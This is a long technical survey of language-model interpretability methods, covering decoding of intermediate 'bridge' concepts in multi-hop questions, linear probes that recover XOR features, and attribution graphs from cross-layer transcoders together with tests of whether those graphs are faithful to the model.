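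Both kinds of processing produced correct answers. Across tasks, the visibility of the bridge accounted for only about 22% of the variation in accuracy. It didn't indicate success within tasks either. The bridge was fainter on average when the answer was wrong, but in several individual tasks it was clearly present before a wrong answer, so the experimenters attribute most of the average difference to the mix of tasks.

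The visibility score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 for 82% of examples, which Khandelwal and Pavlick describe as a bimodal distribution. This is weaker evidence for two mechanisms than it seems, because the range between 0.1 and 0.5 covers only ranks 3 to 10. If the best ranks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, about 88% of examples would fall outside that range. The difference between tasks is more convincing, since nearly every antonym-then-Spanish example had a visible bridge and almost no film example did.

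### Where direct processing might come from

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that the model skips the bridge when its embeddings already relate the input to the answer in a simple way. For each task, they looked for a single vector $t$ such that

$$\text{answer} \approx \text{input} + t$$

where "input" is the average embedding of the input's tokens and "answer" is the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. This is the same kind of relation as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". They fitted $t$ on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better this translation fitted a task, the less visible the bridge was, with an $r^2$ of 0.65. The average over five models was 0.66.

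The correlation is strong, but it is based on about a dozen tasks per model. Measuring visibility with a patchscope instead of the logit lens lowered $r^2$ to 0.30. A translation can also fit well just because a task's answers lie close together, as the first tokens of birth years probably do. In that case, a good fit would not show that the model goes straight from film to year.

The film result might also arise because the logit lens missed the bridge entity, the director. An antonym is often a single token, but the logit lens has to detect a director from a first token such as "Martin", which the model may have no reason to prepare for output. The patchscope check gave broadly similar results, but the version used also reads out single tokens.

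They also tested whether the visible bridges affect the answer. Suppose the model is finding the Spanish antonym of "bogus", and the experimenters insert a vector from a run on the German antonym of "philosophical". If the vector carries the bridge "practical", the output should move towards "práctico". In the antonym tasks, the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95 on their measure, while the Spanish answer for the new word rose by 0.20 and the German one by 0.24. So the vector carried some of the new bridge, but its main effect was to remove the old answer. The rise in the German answer suggests that the vector also carried either the German answer itself or the request for German.

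### Two-hop questions

Biran and colleagues found bridges much more consistently, using questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They built 82,020 of these and tried to remove the ones a model could answer by a shortcut. If a model also produced "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", they dropped the question for that model. They then applied patchscopes to six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters.

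At the last token of "Imagine", they decoded John Lennon or the equivalent bridge in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly. The final answer appeared later, at the last token of the prompt. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the answer at layer 16.9. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar order. The bridge had a high probability at the position of the first relation by layer 5, and the probability of the final answer began to rise at the position of the second relation after that layer.

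Whether the bridge could be decoded was again a poor predictor of whether the model would answer correctly. In LLaMA 3 8B, it could be decoded for 46% of both the correctly and the incorrectly answered questions, though it appeared about three layers later in the incorrect ones. Biran and colleagues suggest that the second hop then starts too late, in layers that no longer hold the necessary facts. To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, giving the model more layers to finish. With the best choice of layers, this corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. A 32-layer model offers nearly 500 such choices, so some of these corrections may be due to chance. *Patchscopes* also reports correcting two-hop errors by moving a vector that probably held the bridge to where the second hop needed it, but only 46 queries met the conditions for that test.

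Patchscopes also recovered the correct final answer for 33% to 65% of the questions that the models got wrong. The models may have found these answers but failed to output them, or the decoder may have completed the computation itself.

Yang et al. (2024) studied two-hop recall with interventions, which don't depend on a decoder. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick, the study tested for each hop separately and for whether both occurred together. Differences in the prompts may partly explain why Khandelwal and Pavlick got different results. Yang's and Biran's groups both named the two relations in their prompts, and a phrase like "the performer of Imagine" directly describes John Lennon. A prompt that only pairs films with years is a weaker cue for the director.

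### Longer chains, and answers that appear first

With more than two hops, the final answer can become decodable at an earlier layer than the first bridge. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied patchscopes to questions with up to four hops in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. On two-hop questions in Llama 3, the bridge came first, as expected. It was decodable at the subject from layer 4.6 on average, and the answer was decodable at the last token from layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the final answer was decodable from layer 4.2 and the first bridge from layer 5.6.

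If the model computed each hop from the one before, this couldn't happen. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including likely answers, and that attention in later layers picks out the relevant ones. Shortcuts are a likely source of the early answers. The experimenters kept only questions where the model got every hop and the whole chain right, but it may also have been able to answer some of these from just a few words of the question.

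The decoder could also be responsible for the inversion. On the four-hop questions, all five entities from the subject to the final answer first became decodable at the subject token between layers 4.1 and 5.6. Either the model recalls the whole chain at nearly the same depth, or the patchscope is filling in related facts. Liu and colleagues filtered out doubtful generations because of the second possibility and still found the inversion.

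They also measured how much these early signals matter by corrupting activations one position at a time. In GPT-J, corrupting the last tokens in shallow layers reduced the probability of the correct answer more than corrupting the subject did. In Llama 3, the stronger model, corrupting those tokens had much less effect than corrupting the subject. An answer decodable at layer 4 may therefore contribute little to the final output.

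### Unspoken steps in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for bridges in more recent models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a variant of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ gives the average effect, over a thousand prompts, of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the last layer at the same and later positions. It translates layer $\ell$'s coordinates into the last layer's, whereas the logit lens assumes they are the same. The tuned lens, another common variant, learns its translation by predicting the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it therefore tends to decode the answer early and miss the bridge.

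Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses this intermediate concept, the experimenters swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and left everything else unchanged. The answer changed to "6". On 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps made the answer that fits the new intermediate concept the most likely output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

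The "ant" direction might have contained a bit of "6", in which case the swap would have inserted the answer directly. To check this, the experimenters also swapped the answers' directions. The bridge swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model probably computes the answer from the bridge. Longer calculations can leave several visible steps. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 about eight percentage points of depth later, and 49 only in the final layers.

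The unsuccessful swaps are hard to interpret because the model might have reached the answer another way or represented the bridge along other directions. Two further experiments by Gurnee and colleagues give clear examples of both decoding errors.

A lens can find an intermediate concept in a model even when the model's output doesn't depend on that representation. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage that never named its language. The J-lens showed the word "Spanish" at similar rates in every task. When the experimenters swapped it for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it still continued in Spanish. Both tasks require knowing the language, but only the first depended on the representation the lens found.

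The J-lens can miss a variable that the model is tracking. When the model continued texts whose lines all had about the same width, it broke its lines in roughly the right place, which requires some record of their length. But the lens showed almost no number words, so someone relying on it alone would have concluded that the model wasn't tracking line length. When the experimenters asked for the number of characters in a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't affect where the model broke its lines.

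### Why XOR shouldn't be readable

Linear probes can find variables that seem to have no use at all. The clearest case is exclusive or (XOR), written $a \oplus b$, which is 1 when exactly one of two features is on. If the activations contain $a$ and $b$ only as two added directions, a linear probe can't read it, for the same reason that no neuron could pick out black circles and white triangles from separate colour and shape units. With weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and an offset $t$, the probe's outputs $s(a,b)$ satisfy

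$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = \alpha + \beta + 2t = s(1,0) + s(0,1)$$

so the two on the left can't both be negative while the two on the right are positive. At best, the probe gets three of the four cases right, for example by reading "$a$ or $b$". That gives 75% accuracy if the four cases are equally common. Other features don't help if they are independent of $a$ and $b$, because they add the same amount in all four cases.

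Accuracy above 75% therefore means that the activations contain something beyond the sum of the two features. A direction for "$a$ and $b$" would be enough, because

$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2ab$$

The extra direction can be weak, as long as there is little noise along it.

### Probes that recover it anyway

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks set out to disprove Rohin Shah's suggestion that language models often represent XORs. He gave LLaMA-2-13B statements about where cities are, half of them negated, and put either "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He then trained linear probes on the final token's activations at layer 14. The probes recovered every XOR he tried with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, including whether a statement begins with "Alice" or contains "not" but not both, which a model has no obvious reason to compute.

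The effect may not be universal. In a different model, one commenter paired "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes for each feature scored above 90%, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%, the limit for purely additive features. The commenter reported this with low confidence. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, others found XOR accuracy above 75% only in the last layer at one stage of training.

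Several explanations came up in the discussion:

- The features may interfere while the model computes them. If the same attention heads fetch "Alice" and "not", they have less attention to give to each when both are present, so the vector for "Alice" changes slightly whenever "not" appears. A probe can pick up that change even though the model has no XOR feature.
- Many other features may each correlate a little with the combination, and the probe adds them up. Marks gave this the most weight, though he found it surprising that such a mixture would be almost perfectly accurate.
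- Some combinations may be useful. Combining a feature with "not" is a plausible way to handle negation, and the model might compute many such combinations without needing all of them.

None of these has decisive evidence behind it. Only the last gives later layers a reason to read any of the XORs.

XOR directions can also make a probe for an ordinary feature unreliable. If someone trains a probe for $a$ on data in which $b$ is always off, $a$ and $a \oplus b$ are identical, so the probe may weight both directions equally. Once $b$ is on, $a \oplus b$ becomes the opposite of $a$, the two contributions cancel, and accuracy drops to chance. Real probes usually do better. Marks's probes for whether a statement was true transferred well from "Alice" statements to "Bob" statements, though less well from plain statements to negated ones. The XOR directions accounted for less of the variation in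 the activations than "Alice" and "not" did, so a probe would normally give them less weight.

### Controls for a decoded variable

A probe can succeed because it has learned the labels itself. A control task checks for this by training the probe on meaningless labels, such as one of two classes assigned to each word at random. If the probe does nearly as well on these as on the real labels, its success is weak evidence about the model. Marks had about 2,400 training statements and activations with 5,120 dimensions, so a linear probe could fit almost any set of labels. His results therefore depend on the probe's accuracy on statements it hadn't seen.

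Even testing on held-out data can give misleading results. Some of Marks's probes scored well below 50%, though a probe with nothing to find should score about 50%. In a small balanced dataset, if true statements about India are overrepresented in the training set, false ones will be overrepresented in the test set. A probe that learns to label statements about India as true will then do worse than guessing.

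A random baseline applies the same probe to a network that hasn't learned anything. Marks shuffled the weights within each of LLaMA's weight matrices and repeated the experiment. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", because each word keeps the same embedding wherever it occurs, but their accuracy on the XOR of the two no longer exceeded 75%. So the XOR signal depends on what the model learned. However, Hänni and colleagues proved that very wide random layers can produce readable combinations under some conditions. In another commenter's test with ten random MLP layers, XOR became readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature.

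Neither control shows that the model uses what the probe finds. Testing that requires an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the bridges in 90 two-hop prompts by averaging activations from other prompts with the same bridge. They split each probe direction into a part made of J-lens directions, with 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when they also kept the J-lens part from changing in later layers. Most of what the probes found was therefore correlated with the bridge but had little effect on the answer.

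Another control is to supply the bridge in the prompt. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) compares three kinds of question to find attention heads that carry the bridge to the final answer. One asks for the bridge, one asks the whole two-hop question, and one states the bridge and asks only for the second hop. A head that carries an inferred bridge should matter for the first two kinds but not the third. This comparison rules out heads that matter for every question, which testing only two-hop questions could not do.

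Decoding is also used to check heads that matter only in particular languages. In one example, a patchscope produced "Australia" from a question in Korean. The check is lenient because a head passes if the bridge appears anywhere in the generated text. It also reads the whole layer's vector, so the information may have come from another head or an earlier layer.

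## Tracing circuits from feature to feature, and checking the traces

Circuit tracing is meant to show how one intermediate result in a computation leads to the next. It assigns a strength to every connection between latents, so that a researcher can follow an answer back to the words in the prompt. Decoders can find the intermediate results, and swaps can show that an answer depends on them, but neither method shows how one result leads to another.

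### Why SAE latents don't give circuits

Suppose one SAE has "red" and "square" latents before an MLP layer, and another has a "red square" latent after it. If the layer computes the combination with the neuron $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 when "red" and "square" are on and 0 when they are off, the connection from "red" to "red square" has no single strength. Turning "red" on adds 1 to the neuron's output if "square" is on and changes nothing otherwise. A researcher can measure the slope at one input, but the result may not hold for others. And since each neuron reads from many latents, nearly every earlier latent is connected to nearly every later one. Ameisen and colleagues point out that finding circuits requires decomposing computations, which SAEs don't do because they decompose representations.

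A transcoder avoids this by standing in for the MLP layer and predicting its output $y$ from its input $x$:

$$a = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x) \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a$$

The only nonlinearity is now the threshold inside each latent. If we ignore attention for now, latent $s$ can directly affect a later latent $t$ only by adding its decoder direction $d_s$ to the residual stream, which $t$ reads along its encoder direction $e_t$. The direct connection therefore has a fixed strength, $d_s \cdot e_t$.

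Transcoders also avoid some of the copying that made co-firing modules hard to interpret, because information that passes a layer unchanged isn't part of the layer's output. But in many models the norm of the residual stream vector grows a lot from layer to layer, so a layer may have to write the same information again, more strongly, to keep it readable. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents.

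The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merges such chains. Each latent reads from one layer but has a separate decoder for that layer and every later one, so the predicted output of layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a single early "Copenhagen" latent can replace the whole chain. In example graphs for one capital-city analogy, the average path from the prompt to the answer was 2.3 steps long with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

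### From a replacement model to a graph

Replacing the output of every MLP layer with the CLT's prediction of it gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, about 88 of them active per token. The replacement model built from this CLT chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. These prompts included only cases where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest ones.

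Matching half of the time isn't enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They record the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the CLT's prediction and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on every other, and the scaling factors in the normalization steps. The local model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The added constants guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

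With these parts frozen, attention heads only multiply vectors by constant matrices. The strength of an edge (a connection in the graph) is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source latent and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$, through the residual stream and through attention heads. The incoming edges add up to the target's pre-activation. Suppose a "Texas" latent gets 3 from a "Dallas" latent, 1 from a "state" latent and 1 from the error constants. Its pre-activation is 5, and the latent fires if that is above its threshold.

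The resulting attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: tokens in the prompt, active latents, possible output tokens and errors. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the CLT does not explain where the errors come from. For a scrambled request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

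Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If $A$ is the table of rescaled edges, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Researchers prune each graph to the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which usually removes nine nodes in ten. Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group latents with similar roles by hand. In one prompt that asked for an acronym, three latents responded to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping methods, but none was good enough to replace grouping by hand.

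Grouping can also help with latents that are too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them. They found none, and latents in larger CLTs tended to cover fewer of the prompts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a CLT of 30 million latents. After the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. The grouped graph has four main routes:

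- "Dallas" latents, with some help from "state" latents, activate a "Texas" group. Its members respond to various specific Texas-related contexts, and together they stand for the state.
- "Capital" latents activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals.
- "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "Austin", partly through a "say Austin" group.
- "Dallas" also connects directly to "say Austin", without going through "Texas".

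The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model by setting groups of features to minus two times their normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" also reduced "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital". The model's output shifted to other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). When they suppressed "say a capital", the most likely next word was "Texas".

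They then suppressed "Texas" and activated a group of latents from a similar prompt about another place:

| Group put in place of "Texas" | Strength | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

Nothing in the prompt points to Constantinople, so the inserted latents must have determined the answer. This is good evidence that the model can use a representation of the place to find the capital. Latents for places that aren't US states had to be inserted at four times the strength, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these latents fit less naturally into this circuit.

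The swaps are weaker evidence about how the second step works. In the graph, "Texas" and "say a capital" contribute separately to "Austin", so simple addition could produce the right capital, as with the country modules. The swaps also can't measure how much the direct route from Dallas contributes. Setting "Texas" to a negative value removes its support for "Austin" and also suppresses that answer, which could overwhelm a shortcut that normally matters. Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative values to change an answer, probably because their latents capture only part of each mechanism.

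The method also guarantees some of the confirmation. The interventions hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so a latent's direct effect on another latent within those layers has to match the graph. Effects further along, especially on the answer, are a better test because they could fail to match, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the output as the most important evidence.

The examples are successes that they selected. By their estimate, the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

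### Adding two numbers

Circuits are easier to interpret in arithmetic, because a researcher can test a latent on every sum of two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found parallel routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One computes the last digit, and others estimate the size of the sum with varying precision. The last-digit route contains a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which activates latents for sums ending in 5. The routes then combine to give 95.

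The intermediate latent is necessary for the same reason that one neuron couldn't pick out just black circles and white triangles. A latent that adds up separate inputs for the two numbers can't respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also responding to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A general "sum is 5" latent therefore has to build on latents that recognise particular pairs.

Suppressing the "ends in 6" latents disabled the last-digit route but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the "ends in 9" latents gave 91. It is doubtful that the model got these wrong last digits by adding the remaining digit to itself, because 9 + 9 would explain the 8 in 98, but 6 + 6 would have given 92 instead of 91.

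These experiments also showed how easily people mislabel latents. The researchers had relied on ordinary text when they labeled the "6 plus 9" latent "sum ends in 5", because a number ending in 5 usually followed. They could correct the label only because they could check every possible sum, and they can't check every possible example of a concept like "harmful request".

### How well the graphs predict the model

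Ameisen and colleagues give several measures of fidelity. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. For one prompt about patent examiners, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. A more lenient score, which gives credit for partly explained nodes, was 0.80 with the CLT and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, so the CLT had little advantage on that measure.

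They also ablated every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded the effect on later latents. The rank correlation between the effects predicted from the graphs and the observed effects was 0.72. In a more general test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew with each further layer, so a long path through a graph is less reliable than a single edge.

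The graphs show only active latents, so they can miss steps that work by suppression. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for familiar names turn off "can't answer" latents. When the model answers a question about a familiar person, the inactive "can't answer" latents are part of the explanation, but the graph omits them by default.

Averaging over many prompts doesn't yet give a reliable general circuit. Many of the large fixed weights between CLT latents connect latents that never fire together in ordinary text, and these weights are probably interference from superposition. Weighting each connection by how often its two latents are active together makes the connections much easier to interpret, but then co-firing partly determines which ones look important. This weighting also hides suppression, since a latent that reliably turns another off never fires alongside it.

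An outside replication, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on GPT-2 Small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna and co-authors had previously found neurons that promote years above the starting year and suppress years below it. The CLT's next-token accuracy was 59%, and many of its latents were relevant to the task. But some of the most influential latents promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, while another contributed only when the starting year ended in 11. Goodfire notes that such narrow latents look more like entries in a lookup table than the original neurons do. Goodfire chose the latents using a single prompt, so combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

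### Explaining where attention goes

Freezing attention leaves out much of what binding requires. If a model matches identity tags to work out that Ann loves pie, the matching happens when an attention head computes which tokens to attend to, and a graph with frozen attention treats the result as fixed. For example, given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it.

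Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break down the attention score itself. The score depends on the vector $x_q$ at the position that is looking (the query) and the vector $x_k$ at the position it may look at (the key). If both are sums of latents, the score is a sum over pairs:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i^{(q)} f_j^{(k)}\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j$$

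Here $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for each head, and the formula leaves out offsets and SAE errors. Each term pairs a query latent with a key latent. In the "Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" latents at "Sally" from these heads' attention calculation made the model give common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

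Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how the model answers whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour in the question fits, others attend to it when the colour doesn't fit, and each group passes on a different signal. Lowering a "yellow" latent and raising a "red" one, only in what these heads read, changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the banana's colour and then compares it with the colour in the question, so a question that seems to call for two steps may need only a match between two latents. The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

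With this extension, two transcoder latents several layers apart can interact through a huge number of chains of heads, so Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, which limits each edge to one layer of attention. But this brings back the original problem that connections through MLP layers aren't linear and may hold only for one prompt. The method also explains the score for each position separately, although how much a head attends to one position also depends on the scores of the others.

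### A known circuit that the tracer gets wrong

All these checks use models whose true circuits are unknown or only partly known. For a stricter test, a small group of experimenters set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons, which detect the two ways in which each XOR can be true. The second layer has one neuron, which fires only if both XORs are true. The network has residual connections, and each of the nine values has its own direction. For the input $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$, $d=1$, the network computes:

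| Layer | Neuron | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First | $e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1)$ | 1 |
| First | $f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$ | 0 |
| First | $g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1)$ | 0 |
| First | $h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$ | 1 |
| Second | $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$ | 1 |

If $c$ were 1 instead, $h$ would be 0, the sum in the last row would be $1-1=0$, and the network would output 0.

The experimenters trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents for each layer. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used only eight first-layer latents and none from the second layer. Four of the eight each responded to one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and the other four detected that one of the XORs was false. On the input in the table, one latent detects the complete pattern and writes $e$, $h$ and $i$ at once.

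A graph built from this CLT would show the inputs leading to $e$ and $h$ and also directly to $i$, with no connection from $e$ and $h$ to $i$. But the real network computes $i$ from $e$ and $h$, so setting $e$ to zero before the second layer makes $i$ equal $\text{ReLU}(0+1-1)=0$. In the CLT, $i$ stays at 1 because the first-layer latent has already written it. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept both steps, and their second-layer latents read only from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

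### Why the extra decoders are nearly free

The sparsity penalty explains why a CLT would skip a step. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, an active latent costs

$$\lambda \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W \rVert\, a\big)$$

where $a$ is its activation, $c$ is a constant and $\lVert W \rVert$ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one long vector. If each decoder has length 1, a latent that writes to one layer has $\lVert W \rVert = 1$, and one that writes to two has $\lVert W \rVert = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Using a separate latent for each layer would give a total of 2. With ten layers, the comparison is 3.16 against 10. It's the same saving that favours a single "red triangle" latent over separate ones, except that here the CLT merges steps instead of properties.

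The $\tanh$ makes the reduction in the penalty larger, because it levels off at 1. If $c \cdot a = 2$, the penalty (leaving out $\lambda$) is 0.96 for a latent with one decoder, 0.99 for a latent with two decoders, and 1.93 for two separate latents. In a CLT that fixes the number of active latents instead of using a penalty, an extra decoder on the same latent doesn't add to that number.

Lookup tables grow quickly, however. If the function required $k$ XORs to be true, a table would need a latent for each of the $2^k$ true cases, while the two-step circuit would need $2k+1$ neurons. For ten XORs, the table would need 1,024 latents and the circuit 21 neurons. The experimenters acknowledge that such shortcuts may be impractical for many computations in language models. The toy result shows that a CLT can reproduce a network's outputs perfectly and still give the wrong circuit, but it doesn't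 show how often this happens in practice.

### GPT-2, Gemma 2 and a software licence

If CLTs skip steps in language models, an unusually large share of their active latents should be in the early layers. To test this, a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders were both trained on GPT-2 Small with the same data and with the loss summed over all layers. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in its first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

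Researchers used existing dictionaries to build attribution graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma-2-2B, then added up the contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. The total grew steadily across layers with per-layer transcoders, but with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), nearly all of it came from the first two layers.

Both results fit the theory, but they also fit the harmless explanation that CLTs are doing what they were designed for. If a "Copenhagen" latent at the first layer replaces a chain of seven, the early layers will seem to do more even if the CLT hasn't skipped anything. Cutting the connection between two layers in the original model could separate the two cases. The cut should do less damage if the layers only repeat the same information than if they depend on one another's results.

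A more specific example comes from Gemma-2-2B, which predicts "sell" with near certainty after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer transcoders show two late groups of latents, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs in lists. The second group also fired outside the licence, at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing it changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and in an invented licence shifted the prediction to words such as "publishing".

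The CLT has no counterpart to this group. In its graph, the answer depends mostly on latents in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or fire almost everywhere. A researcher using only the CLT would conclude that the model had memorised the phrase, while one using the per-layer transcoders would conclude that it combines general grammar with some memory of the licence. The experimenters acknowledge that either account could be right, because nobody knows the true circuit. Steering showed that a general verb direction affects the prediction, which favours the second account.

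### What counts as the wrong circuit

Commenters questioned whether the toy result matters if the CLT's outputs are always correct. One thought a faithful one-layer CLT should be possible, since a single MLP layer can compute the function. An experimenter replied that the real circuit has two steps, so a one-step description can't be faithful to it, however well it predicts the output.

Another commenter cared about faithfulness only where it affects predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. Such values could distinguish a lookup table from the original network. A lookup neuron for the input in the table could be $\text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$, with similar neurons for the other three true cases. Their sum matches the original network on all 16 inputs, but for $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the original outputs 1 and the lookup version outputs 0. The trained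 CLT may have different weights, so its output could differ. The experimenter liked the suggestion but didn't accept matching predictions as a definition of faithfulness, because two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still use different steps.

A third objection was that the licence example might show only that this particular CLT had missed a latent. The reply was that the loss encourages such omissions, though the experimenters agreed they needed more cases.

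Their most promising remedy was to penalise the length of each decoder separately. One commenter had tried this on Qwen 3 and found little change in how active latents were spread across layers. The $\tanh$ may explain this, since in the calculation above, adding the lengths separately raises the penalty for the second decoder only from 0.03 to 0.04. Another proposal, which the experimenters haven't tested, is to let latents write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest jumps.

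Because CLT training favors leaving out intermediate steps, the appearance of "Texas" in the Dallas graph makes that step more credible, and the swaps also support it. The direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is less certain. It could be a real shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku or a place where the CLT skipped a step.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with a better dictionary, the usual tests may not identify a single explanation. In 2025, Méloux and co-authors studied networks small enough to search systematically for possible explanations. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and more than one algorithm could pass causal tests on the same network.

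A small example shows how two interpretations can survive such tests. Take two inputs that are 0 or 1, and let

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a+b) \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1) \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

This computes XOR. One reading is that $h_1$ is "$a$ or $b$" and $h_2$ is "$a$ and $b$", and the network computes "or, but not and". Another is that $h_1$ counts the true inputs and $h_2$ cancels the count when it reaches two. If we copy $h_1$ or $h_2$ from a run on one input into a run on another and record only whether the output is above zero, every result fits both readings. Recording the exact output can distinguish them, because copying $h_1$ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0) gives 2, which fits only the counting reading.

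Finer tests can therefore rule out some explanations. Whether we need a unique explanation depends on what we want to use it for. Méloux and co-authors suggest that it may be enough for an explanation to predict the model's behaviour and let people control it. That would be enough for someone who wants to change an answer, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model computed the state before the capital.

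### Working from the weights

Transcoders learn from activations, so they can invent a route that the network's weights don't contain. Other methods start with the weights themselves. Parameter decomposition, which Braun and co-authors introduced in 2025, splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original:

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n$$

Training favors simple components, only a few of which are needed on any one input. In the Boolean network, the first layer's weights don't write to $i$, so a component could add a direct route from the inputs only if another component cancelled it. This makes a skipped step harder to introduce, but it doesn't guarantee that the split into components is unique. The first demonstrations used toy models.

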